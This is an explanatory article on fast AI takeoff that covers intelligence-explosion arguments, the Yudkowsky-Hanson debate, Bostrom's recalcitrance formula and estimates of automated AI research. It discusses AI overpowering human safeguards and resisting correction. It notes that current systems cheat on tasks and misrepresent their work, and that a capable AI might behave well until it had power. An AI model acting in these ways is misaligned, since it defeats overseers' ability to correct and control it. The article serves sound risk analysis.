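# Fast AI takeoff and the case for urgent alignment work

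## What a fast takeoff is, and why alignment researchers care

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months or less. In most accounts of how this could happen, AI takes over the work of improving AI, so each system helps build a more capable successor. Researchers disagree about whether the process would accelerate that sharply. The dispute matters a great deal to alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, because a takeoff of a few months would leave little time to find and fix mistakes.

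The British statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, spells out a step that Good left implicit, which is that the better machine can design a still better one, and so on, provided that each gain in general ability brings a gain in the ability to do AI research.

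Worry about control is older still. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) places this passage at the start of the modern argument. Good was more hopeful and thought human survival depended on building the machine early. It would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes that condition along with Good's forecast that the machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century. The forecast was wrong, but that does not undermine Good's argument, which concerns what happens once such a machine exists, whenever that may be.

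### Self-improvement and alignment

Good's loop is now called recursive self-improvement, a term popularised in the 2000s by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. In its broadest sense, it means AI helping to make better AI, which then helps more. Ord uses the term this way, including cases where people still do almost all of the work or where the gains quickly fizzle out. The loop is already running in this sense. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites AI companies' own reports that their models speed up their research.

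Other writers use the term in a much stronger sense. In *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, written for the news site Axios, Scribner (2026) explains it as a model's ability to build better versions of itself without human guidance. A claim that recursive self-improvement "has begun" can therefore be true in Ord's sense but false in Scribner's. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) found the usage so inconsistent that they built their analysis around self-sustaining acceleration instead, meaning progress that keeps speeding up even when outside inputs, such as human labour or training compute, don't grow.

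The distinction exposes a gap in Good's argument. A machine could take over AI research entirely and still fail to set off an explosion, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, if new ideas become harder to find faster than the machine gets better at finding them, or if some slow step in the loop holds up all the others. "Unquestionably" was too strong. An intelligence explosion, in the sense that Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give the phrase, is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Whether recursive self-improvement leads there is an empirical matter. (Cunningham and colleagues reserve the phrase for something stricter and more mathematical, capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally.)

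Alignment concerns what a capable system does with its ability. Present systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, as Chan and colleagues note. Developers can tolerate much of this as long as people catch the behaviour, find its cause and change the next version. This takes time, and it works only while the faulty system is too weak to do lasting damage or resist correction. A fast takeoff could leave developers too little time to correct a system before it becomes powerful enough to do either.

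### Four questions that people run together

Disputes about takeoff usually involve at least four separate questions. The first is about timelines, or when a given level of AI will arrive. The second is how long takeoff will last once it begins. The third is whether capability will jump well above its earlier trend, which researchers call a discontinuity, or climb steeply but smoothly. The fourth is whether a single project will pull far ahead of everyone else or many companies and countries will advance together.

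The terms "slow" and "fast" takeoff have caused a lot of confusion. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, traces much of it to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who popularised "slow takeoff" as a name for smooth growth and also expected advanced AI later than some others did. Readers took the phrase to mean that there was plenty of time. The post argues that a smooth takeoff may well finish at an earlier date than a sudden one, because AI would have been contributing to AI research all along instead of being put to serious use there only near the end.

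One reader of the post described a scenario in which timelines are long but takeoff is fast and continuous. Suppose that building ever larger models is enough to reach superhuman AI, that doing so takes 10^34 arithmetic operations, and that the first AI able to transform the economy takes 3 × 10^33, a little under a third as many. Assembling that much computing power might take decades, but the two milestones could still be only a year apart, without any jump in capability. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes a case for AI that arrives soon and then improves gradually (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work).

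The number of projects is harder to separate from speed. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in an essay for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, expect a slower takeoff to involve more parties, because competitors have time to catch up and developers have time to license out copies. Acceleration tends to reduce the number of parties by extending the leader's advantage. Suppose a laboratory is three months ahead of its nearest rival when progress becomes ten times faster. If the rival stays three months behind on the calendar, the lead grows to two and a half years of progress at the ordinary pace. This is only a tendency, since two laboratories that are level when the acceleration starts could go through a very fast takeoff side by side.

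### Two ways to measure speed

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff by the time from human-level general intelligence in a machine to radical superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The length matters because it affects how people could respond. A legislature can act within decades, and perhaps within a year or two, but hardly within a few hours.

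Cotton-Barratt and Ord draw the lines differently. They count months, weeks or days as fast, and years or decades as slow, so a six-month takeoff is fast in their scheme and moderate in Bostrom's. Defining when a takeoff starts and ends is harder than choosing these categories. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, says the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous. AI systems surpass experts at some tasks while failing at others that people find easy, so there may never be a day when observers agree that a machine has reached human level.

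Christiano avoided the problem by measuring the world economy. He defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and as fast otherwise. At 3% growth a year, the economy doubles in about 23 years, while doubling in four requires about 19% a year. The name "slow" is therefore misleading for anyone who thinks of slow change as manageable, since even a slow takeoff would be an upheaval without precedent in modern economic history. Christiano predicted a slow takeoff because he thought that merely very powerful AI would transform the world before incredibly powerful AI existed.

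A hypothetical growth path shows how much the two measures can differ. It follows another LessWrong post, *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, in treating world output as what people produce plus what AI produces. Suppose that people produce 100 units every year, and that AI's output grows two-and-a-half-fold every year and reaches 200 units in year 4. Total output from year 0 to year 5 is then roughly 105, 113, 132, 180, 300 and 600. It nearly triples in the four years before its first one-year doubling, which happens between year 4 and year 5, so this takeoff is slow by Christiano's test.

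Exactly the same growth figures are compatible with a takeoff that is fast by Bostrom's measure. In one such scenario, the economy's AI is a patchwork of specialised systems until year 4, and none of them matches people across the board. Early in year 4, a laboratory finishes a general system at about human level and sets it to improving its own software. Three days later, the laboratory has a system far beyond any human expert.

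Yudkowsky had a different complaint about the economic test. In the exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky expected world growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI abruptly ended human life. He thought regulation and slow adoption would keep earlier systems, however capable, from affecting the output figures. An economist tracking Christiano's measure would then see nothing unusual until it was too late to matter. World output is a reasonable gauge of how much AI has already changed the world by the time the most powerful systems appear. Clock time is a better measure of how long developers have to react, even though its endpoints are blurred.

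### The argument for urgency

Cotton-Barratt and Ord give two reasons why the length of a takeoff matters so much for safety work. First, alignment researchers do not know what form the most powerful systems will take, so some of their current work may turn out to be of no help. A slow takeoff would give them time to work with systems close to the most powerful ones, which could make their work several times more valuable. Second, a slow takeoff would alarm the public, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord think this concern might bring perhaps hundreds of times as much work as had gone before. A takeoff of weeks would be too short for either benefit, and society would have to rely mostly on what researchers had already done.

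The full case for urgency depends on four premises. Its defenders do not need to be sure of all four, but anyone who thinks one is very unlikely has a reason to resist the conclusion in this form.

1. AI automates AI research. Part of this has happened. Chan and colleagues cite figures from the AI company Anthropic: in March 2026 AI did 1% of the company's research and development work with people supervising only in broad terms, and by August the share was 26%. Complete automation is a further claim, and the remaining work may be the hardest to hand over. "The case from automated AI research" sets out the reasons to expect it, and "Is AI research already speeding up?" compares them with measurements from inside the laboratories.

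2. Progress then explodes. Once AI systems match expert researchers at running costs like today's, according to Chan and colleagues, the computing power of one leading developer could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, where such companies now employ thousands. That is a very large increase in labour. It produces an explosion only if it outweighs the growing difficulty of new discoveries and the limits on computing power, data and time. "The case for a sudden explosion" and "The case against an explosion" cover the arguments, while "Do research gains outrun diminishing returns?" turns to the numbers.

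3. The resulting systems can overpower human safeguards. Speed alone does not establish this. Chan and colleagues allow that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it did so generally, and that in largely digital fields such as cyber security the defences might improve as quickly as the threats. It also matters how many projects take part, since a lone leader's systems would meet less capable opposition than those of one competitor among several. "Which alignment failures depend on a fast takeoff?" examines what an AI would have to be able to do.

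4. Failures appear too late to correct. Ord argues that larger jumps in capability from one release to the next would take away society's chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar point about institutions, which would have no time for extended deliberation and slow trial and error. Continuity matters here as well as duration: if weaker systems show the same faults in milder form, developers get some warning even when events move quickly. "The case for fast but continuous change" considers how much warning to expect. "Which alignment failures depend on a fast takeoff?" then separates the faults that would show themselves early from those that might stay hidden, some of which could stay hidden in a takeoff lasting decades.

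5. So people must solve alignment beforehand. This is the conclusion, and it does not follow from the premises without some help. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could accelerate safety research along with everything else, in which case much of the work might get done during the takeoff. Governments or companies could also lengthen the takeoff on purpose. Ord mentions limits on how much capability may rise in a month, and enforced pauses at set levels. And even someone who accepts that the work must come first still has to decide which work, given how little anyone knows about the systems it is for. "Should a possible fast takeoff set alignment priorities?" takes up that choice.

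## The case for a sudden explosion

The boldest version of the fast-takeoff view holds that one AI project could go from unremarkable to more powerful than the rest of the world within months, or even days. Its supporters call this "foom". Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for it since the 2000s. His case depends on AI staying easy to improve as it passes human level, and on each improvement quickly helping to produce the next. If he is right about both, a rival who starts a week behind may never catch up.

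### Returns on cognitive investment

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats self-improvement as a kind of investment. An AI puts effort into improving its own design or acquiring more computing power, and can then use the added capability to do more of the same. The outcome depends on how much further improvement each round makes possible. Yudkowsky compares this to k in nuclear physics, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a pile of uranium goes on to produce. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1.

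If k is below 1 for AI, self-improvement fizzles out. For instance, if an AI gains only the logarithm of the work it puts in, further rounds of self-improvement soon add almost nothing. If k is slightly above 1, AI speeds up the world economy gradually, and no single system accounts for more than a small part of the total. Yudkowsky expects k to be far above 1.

The speed also depends on how long each round takes. The first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006. Its output doubled every two minutes, and the team shut it down after 28 minutes. The output grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late, from the decay of fission products. If the neutrons that fission releases immediately had produced the same k on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

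Yudkowsky thinks an AI's returns would be fast in this sense, because the AI could rewrite its own code or rent more computers without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. Small gains that arrive quickly can add up to more than large ones that arrive slowly. He compares an investment that pays back a hundredfold in a year with one that grows by 0.1% an hour, which would grow more than six-thousandfold over the year if the gains were reinvested every hour.

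I. J. Good's argument began with a machine that outdoes people at everything, but Yudkowsky thinks a much less capable one would be enough. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so a designer doesn't need to be brilliant if it can make enough attempts. If an explosion is possible at all, an AI as good at computer science as the mathematician John von Neumann, running fast and in many copies, would surely be enough to start one. Yudkowsky guessed that the explosion would begin well before AI reached that level.

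He was much less definite about how long the climb to superintelligence would take, saying it might be seconds, days, months or years. In his illustration, the AI then works out how proteins fold, orders custom proteins from commercial laboratories and uses them to build molecular machinery that gives it a lead no one can close. This part has aged badly, because DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised system, largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020 without giving its owner anything like that lead.

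### Chimpanzees and humans

The main evidence for high returns comes from human evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and look much like scaled-up versions of them. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate the two species, yet humans have landed on the Moon. Natural selection worked in much the same blind way throughout. If every step up in intelligence had needed ten times as much selection as the one before, progress should have slowed drastically. Yudkowsky reads the fossil record as showing steady or slightly accelerating growth in brain size.

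The brain's energy use supports the same conclusion. A human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, so a mutation that let it do the same work with less tissue would save energy. If extra thinking had stopped being useful, evolution should have shrunk the brain after such mutations. Hominid brains grew instead, so better designs must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. Better algorithms could likewise make additional hardware more valuable to an AI.

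Yudkowsky argues that AI could improve faster than hominids did because it could redesign itself. Natural selection improved hominid brains, but hominids never used their growing intelligence to redesign them. An AI that redesigned itself would get better at making further improvements as its intelligence grew. He concludes that a self-improving system will either stall, because it is too weak to find worthwhile improvements, or accelerate, and that few systems should spend long in between.

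One objection to the comparison is that much of the gap between people and chimpanzees comes from language, which lets humans build up knowledge across millions of people and many generations. This could be a threshold that a species crosses only once. Yudkowsky answers that humans may have barely crossed it, since they cannot copy a skill from one head to another as AIs could. But he also gives the reply that the first bit of sharing might be worth more than all the rest. I think this reply is stronger now than in 2013, because language models learn from the written record and so start with much of what human culture has accumulated.

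Selection on brains may also have become much stronger once hominids began to compete mainly by outwitting one another, in which case the large gains came from large inputs. Yudkowsky answers with population genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has roughly a 2s chance of spreading through a population of N individuals, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. For a 3% advantage in a population of 500,000, that means a 6% chance and 875 generations. Mutations with very small benefits mostly disappear, so the ones that built the human brain must each have raised fitness substantially. This argument supports a large reproductive benefit from each mutation better than it supports a large gain in intelligence. If early humans strongly preferred clever mates, as Yudkowsky allows, a slight gain in cleverness could have brought a large reproductive reward.

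Finally, something that was easy for evolution might be hard for engineers. Yudkowsky expects the reverse, because engineers can plan ahead and find designs that evolution almost never does, such as the freely rotating wheel. The evidence is a decent reason to doubt that difficulty rises steeply just above human level, but a poor guide to how quickly AI would improve. Hominid evolution took millions of years, and the prediction of days or months comes almost entirely from the separate assumption that an AI can quickly use its gains to improve itself further.

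### Bostrom's formula

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* puts the same dispute into a simple formula:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, whether from its developers, the wider world or the system itself. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further improvement takes. Bostrom expects optimisation power to rise sharply once the AI does most of the work of improving itself. Whether that produces an explosion depends on how recalcitrance changes in the meantime.

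Suppose an AI starts with an ability of 1 on some scale and at first improves by 1 unit a year. In the first three rows of the table, the AI does all the research, and its effort grows in proportion to its ability. In the last row, people do the research with a fixed effort equal to the AI's initial effort, but recalcitrance is a hundred times lower.

| Who does the research | Recalcitrance | Time for each of five doublings | Time to reach 32 |
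|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | Rises in proportion to ability | 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 years | 31 years |
| The AI | Stays constant | About 8 months each | About 3.5 years |
| The AI | Halves whenever ability doubles | 6 months, 3 months, 6.5 weeks, 23 days, 11 days | Just under a year |
| People, at fixed effort | Constant, a hundred times lower | 4, 7, 15, 29 and 58 days | About 16 weeks |

The first row has full automation of AI research but no acceleration, while the last has a four-month takeoff without self-improvement. The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has a unit of intelligence that gives "doubling" a clear meaning, but they show how much the argument depends on recalcitrance.

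Bostrom gives several reasons why recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, might be low. One is that developers could have nearly everything in place but lack a single insight. Progress would look slow for years, and then the missing idea would take the system from well below human level to well above it almost immediately. Another is that a system could rely on specialised tricks while its general reasoning is still too weak to be useful. Once the general reasoning overtakes the tricks, performance could rise abruptly even though the underlying improvement was gradual.

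The other reasons concern surpluses, which people in the field call overhangs. If the right software arrives late, the world may already have far more computing hardware than the software needs, so the developers can immediately run it faster or in many copies. There may also be a surplus of content. An AI that learns to read with real understanding could quickly absorb whole libraries.

Language models have already used up much of the content surplus, because developers trained them on a large share of the world's text before the models matched people in every area. The hardware surplus is also smaller than it might have been, since developers already train on enormous clusters. Some of it remains, because the computers that train a model can then run a great many copies of it.

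History does not settle how recalcitrance behaves. Computer chips became exponentially cheaper for decades, but this does not necessarily mean that improvement got easier. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* attributes much of the fall in cost to growing effort, because in a range of industries with exponentially falling costs, production took less time to double than costs took to halve. The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised Bostrom's case for low recalcitrance in more detail, as "The case against an explosion" describes.

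### Hanson's reply

Even if AI does improve explosively, it isn't obvious that one project would leave everyone else behind. This was the central disagreement between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, who debated the subject on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. The exchange became well known among people who worry about AI, and Yudkowsky's institute later published it as a free book, which runs to 730 pages according to Haggstrom (2013). The book also includes guest posts and a transcript of a debate the two held in person in 2011.

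Hanson expected AI to develop as farming and industry did. As Scott Alexander summarises it in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, many people invent and improve many technologies, and each one becomes a starting point for others, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. No inventor gets far ahead, because useful ideas come from many places and soon spread. Hanson's earlier work predicted a machine economy that would double in size somewhere between once a month and once a year, but he expected this growth to happen across the whole economy.

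Trade makes this more plausible. A developer that finds a better algorithm can often earn more by selling it widely than by keeping it to itself. Developers that fall behind can buy or copy what the leaders have worked out. Yudkowsky gives the example of China, whose economy was growing at about 8% a year when Australia's was growing at 3%, because China could import existing knowledge.

He answered that ideas do not always spread from one group to another. Chimpanzees never caught up with hominids because they could not import hominid genes. AI projects might be similarly isolated if their designs were so different that an improvement to one was useless to another, or if they kept their discoveries secret. With large enough returns, it would not matter whether ideas could spread. If a discovery led to superintelligence within five seconds, Yudkowsky argued, no rival would happen to make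 the same discovery in that time, and the first project would have no reason to sell it.

The five-second case is deliberately absurd, but it isolates what the two disagreed about. A week's lead matters very little if the decisive stretch of progress takes three years, but it matters a great deal if that stretch takes three days. So Yudkowsky's answer works only if his growth argument is right. He also conceded that a widely shared takeoff was "not completely unthinkable". He was persuaded by Hanson's arguments and by the example of open-source chess programs, which had improved faster because their programmers could borrow from one another.

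Hanson expected successful techniques to reduce the variety of AI designs, making it easier for projects to trade improvements. That has largely happened, and most leading systems now descend from the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. But the leading companies now publish less about how they build their models than they used to, which makes trading improvements harder.

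### Byrnes's missing paradigm

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, has revived the older picture in a form that does not depend on its best-known component, an AI improving itself. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) expects a small group to build superintelligence with little computing power and almost no warning. He thinks large language models will never become superintelligent. He expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of learning algorithm, similar to the human brain's, that nobody has yet worked out.

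Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as a fairly uniform learning system made of around 100 million repeating units. The instructions for building a brain fit into a small genome, and not much evolution happened between chimpanzees and people. Yet this one design enabled humans to invent agriculture, science and rockets, none of which resembles anything early humans needed to do. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core", which AI researchers could find at any time.

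Language models reach useful abilities early because they imitate human writing. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, so it would look unimpressive for a long time. By the time it could do serious intellectual work, according to Byrnes, most of the difficult research would be done. He guesses that going from there to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, whereas he says AI 2027, a detailed forecast of rapid AI progress, envisages millions for the same gap. Training might need only one gaming graphics chip.

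In calendar time, Byrnes's estimate comes to between zero and two years. At the short end, a single training run would pass both points within about a week. Only part of his range counts as a fast takeoff in this reference, because two years is too long. He thinks the new paradigm itself is probably 5 to 25 years away.

In Bostrom's terms, Byrnes expects low recalcitrance, as in the last row of the table. People who expect language models to cause an explosion usually think that recalcitrance is high and rising, but that AI labour will rise even faster. Byrnes also disagrees with Yudkowsky, who put a lot of weight on how good AI would be at AI research. Byrnes thinks that an AI with that much research ability would already be capable of nearly everything else, so self-improvement would only shorten the last part of an already very short takeoff.

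He keeps the chimpanzee comparison, the missing insight and the small group that pulls ahead. He adds a surplus of some 100,000 neuroscience papers, which researchers could mine for details once they understood the brain's design in outline.

The obvious objection is that somebody should have found such a valuable idea by now. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with a lot of money at stake, though he names a few inventions that could have come much sooner, such as wheels on suitcases. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem that was still unproven when he wrote in 2025, despite a million-dollar prize. He argues that many proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover.

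The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a more detailed objection in a reply to Byrnes. He argues that developers will have worse versions of the brain-like algorithm before they have the complete one. These versions would probably need far more computing power, but developers could combine them with language models to get something useful early. Greenblatt expects someone to have automated large parts of AI research on a much bigger cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. He adds that a simple core does not guarantee quick progress. Thirty pages would be enough to explain the core of a modern language model, but making the models as good as they are took years of research.

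In response to part of this, Byrnes argues that anyone who expects a smooth takeoff has to name something that would hold the new paradigm back between its first impressive results and superintelligence, and he can't see what that would be. Greenblatt suggests that early versions might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain, and that closing that gap would take a while. This seems reasonable, since the first working version of a technology is seldom close to the most efficient. Byrnes's estimate of the computing power needed rests largely on his own reading of what the brain computes, and there is no good way to check the estimate until someone builds such a system.

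### MIRI's version

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded in 2000, set out its current position in *The Problem* in 2025. *The Problem* argues that AI is unlikely to stay at human level for long, because nothing special happens to the difficulty of AI research at that level. This argument doesn't require a new paradigm or a small team.

Some of the reasons are physical. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. The width of the birth canal limited the size of human brains, but developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. They can also redesign software far more quickly than evolution can redesign a brain, and MIRI expects AI to take over this work and set off the loop that Good described.

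The essay's main precedent is the board game Go. In about a year, AI went from never having beaten any human professional in a match to never losing a match to the strongest. One system, AlphaGo Zero, taught itself Go from scratch and was far better than any human player within three days. In 2017, Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about what this meant in a pair of posts that the LessWrong page *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists among the debate's later rounds. Yudkowsky thought his view was supported by how quickly a simple method had overtaken centuries of human play. Hanson doubted that success at one game is much evidence of how many separate advances general intelligence requires.

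How fast Go programs passed through the human range depends on where the range begins. If it begins with the weakest professional, they took about a year. Greenblatt, who also counts ordinary skilled players, notes that it took many years in both chess and Go. From AlphaGo Zero's training record, he estimates that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times as much computation. In a game, an AI also gets an accurate score for every attempt and can lose without harm, whereas most research offers neither advantage.

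MIRI keeps the older case's self-improvement loop and its claim that there is plenty of room above human ability. It no longer treats a lone project as necessary, and it says only that superintelligence would follow quickly, without giving a figure for the length of takeoff. It also holds that many alignment problems will not appear in weaker systems, partly because a capable AI could behave well until it had the power to do otherwise. The section "Which alignment failures depend on a fast takeoff?" discusses that possibility further.

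### Do language models count against the case?

The development of language models fits Hanson's view better than Yudkowsky's. In 2013 Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to matter more than hardware, and he dismissed attempts to predict the arrival of AI from growth in computing power alone. Over the next decade, large companies spent more and more on computing, and competitors produced similar systems within months of one another. The models also became able to write essays and code while still failing at things a mouse can do, so they have not followed the path from animal to human intelligence that the chimpanzee comparison relies on.

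The evidence also counts somewhat against his prediction that systems would either stall or break through. He expected few AIs to make steady, significant contributions to their own improvement without setting off an explosion. But according to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI was doing about a quarter of the company's research and development under light supervision by August 2026, and no explosion had followed. So there is a middle ground between stalling and exploding, though a defender could answer that AI may be passing through it very quickly, since the share had been tiny five months earlier.

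On the other hand, a single, fairly simple kind of system now writes software, proves theorems and holds conversations. This should surprise anyone who thought general intelligence would require a separate invention for every skill. It makes Yudkowsky's belief in powerful general algorithms look more plausible, even though finding one did not produce a sudden takeoff.

Byrnes can set most of this aside, because he is talking about a different kind of AI. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026), he argues that language models still get most of their ability from imitating people, and less from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Commenters objected that nobody knows how far continued reinforcement learning might move the models away from imitation. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), Byrnes said that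 the models had become more capable than he would have expected, and he withdrew his earlier claim that they would plateau. He still expects that they will never match the brain in some respects, especially in areas that no human has explored.

His forecast about the role of language models is easier to test. In 2025 Byrnes expected them to remain productivity aids, like search engines and programming tools. Anthropic's figures are evidence against this. They also make it seem less likely that a new paradigm will arrive in a world much like today's, as he envisions, since AIs doing research would be around to find and exploit its early versions. Byrnes has said he isn't sure this matters, because he worries about the period after the new paradigm arrives, whoever discovers it.

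A new paradigm could also arrive soon. Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that the timing depends on how different it would have to be from existing AI. He lists modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017), chatbots trained on human feedback (2022), and models that reason at length before answering (2024) as landmarks on the way to current systems. At that rate, another could come within a few years. But none of these advances took AI from irrelevance to superintelligence in a single step. Developers combined each with what they already had and spent years improving the result. Byrnes's new paradigm would have to behave very differently from all four.

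## The case from automated AI research

In the leading version of the argument in 2026, AI systems first take over the work of a developer's research staff, which makes the workforce far larger. This workforce improves AI software, and the better software lets the same computers support a larger or more capable workforce, which improves the software again. The argument does not depend on a missing insight or a lone project. Under this argument, AI research still gets harder as it advances, but the supply of AI labour could grow faster than the difficulty does.

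In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen if AI could do every task in AI research while the stock of hardware stayed fixed. If progress kept getting faster under those conditions, the result would be a software intelligence explosion. "Software" here covers everything except the computing hardware: algorithms, training data, code, and the tools that developers build around a model. The stock of hardware would probably keep growing in practice, so Eth and Davidson are testing the idea under unfavourable conditions.

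Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* lists AI improving AI software as one of three feedback loops that could drive an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues focus on this loop because it could be the fastest. Developers can use improved software almost immediately, while using a better chip design requires manufacturing and construction that often take years.

The argument reached a wide audience in 2024 through Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence*, which described hundreds of millions of human-level AIs compressing a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. By September 2026 it had support from much more senior people. Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic co-wrote the Chan paper, as Olson (2026) reported for Axios in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence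 explosion"*. They regard an intelligence explosion as possible but far from certain.

### Replacing the researchers

AI research may be easier to automate than most other work. It happens almost entirely on computers, and it often has clear measures of success. AI companies also know their own workflows better than anyone else's, and the first company to automate its research would gain a large advantage.

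The organisation METR tests how long a task AI systems can complete, measured by the time it would take a skilled person. That length doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Chan and colleagues project that, if the recent trend continues, AI systems will be able to complete projects that would take a skilled person several months by the middle of 2028. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who co-wrote that paper, estimates in *Automating AI Research* (2026) a 60% or greater chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor, with no human involved, by the end of 2028.

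A researcher's job involves more than completing months-long tasks, and AI's abilities remain uneven. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from the company's own research that experienced staff can finish in hours or days. The last few tasks to be automated matter a lot for this argument because they can hold up everything else.

Eth and Davidson point out that if AI could do 95% of the work, people could concentrate on the remaining 5%, which would then get twenty times as much human effort. This would help a lot, but it could happen only once. After that, adding more AI workers would do little for the tasks that still needed people. The loop becomes self-sustaining only if AI can do those tasks too, or if automation advances quickly enough that no set of human tasks limits progress for long.

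### Twenty million researchers

To estimate how large an automated workforce could be, Chan and colleagues compare how much text a developer's computers can generate in a day with how much an AI system needs to generate to do a day's research. They measure text in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. OpenAI alone has enough computing power for running models to generate around 10^13 tokens a day, or ten trillion. On a set of AI research tasks, models generated an average of 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing one by the other gives:

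10^13 tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers

That is 20 million, at a company with at most thousands of human researchers. This estimate of 20 million could easily be off by a factor of ten either way, giving a range of 2 million to 200 million.

The method comes from a report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated 7 million in October 2025, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch AI tried two ways of converting tokens into workdays. The first uses the speed of human thought, which is about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. If a model's token did as much work as a person's, OpenAI's estimated 19 trillion tokens a day would equal about 80 million workers. The second uses the number of tokens a model needs for a task. GPT-5 typically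 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, and at that rate the same output equals only 2.4 to 24 million workers.

Epoch AI counts workers only on tasks that AI can already do, while the 20 million figure describes a future in which AI systems match expert researchers. Neither figure means that OpenAI could do the jobs of millions of people today. The 20 million figure also assumes that the future systems would cost no more to run than present ones. That assumption may be wrong at first, since recent models often do better when they spend much longer on a problem. Eth and Davidson consider a system that needs thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. Ten million copies of it would do only as much as a few thousand people. They expect this stage to be short, because the cost of running a model at a given level of ability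 has been falling quickly.

Another reason to treat 20 million as a ceiling on what one company could do with its present computers is that most of the computing power in the estimate currently serves customers. A company that moved all of it to research would lose the revenue that pays for it. But even a tenth of the total would be 2 million researchers, hundreds of times the current staff.

The number of copies should also grow as models get bigger. Under a widely used rule for training language models efficiently, a developer with a hundred times as much training computation should train a model ten times as large on ten times as much data. Each copy then takes ten times as much computation to run, but the computers that trained the model are a hundred times as powerful, so they can run ten times as many copies.

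### From more researchers to faster research

A thousand times as much labour would speed up research by less than a thousand times, because researchers duplicate one another's work and some steps have to wait for others. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect. In a July 2026 report summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the economist Phil Trammell argued that progress could be limited by how well millions of virtual researchers can divide, coordinate and recombine their work. These researchers would also have to share a fixed amount of computing power for experiments.

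In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) roughly estimate how much automating AI research would speed up software progress. They imagine a developer replacing each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, so that research labour rises 900-fold. In their simple economic model, the extra copies speed up software progress by a factor of 2.8 and the faster thinking by a factor of 5.5, for a combined factor of about 15. The faster thinking contributes more because it does not create the same coordination problems.

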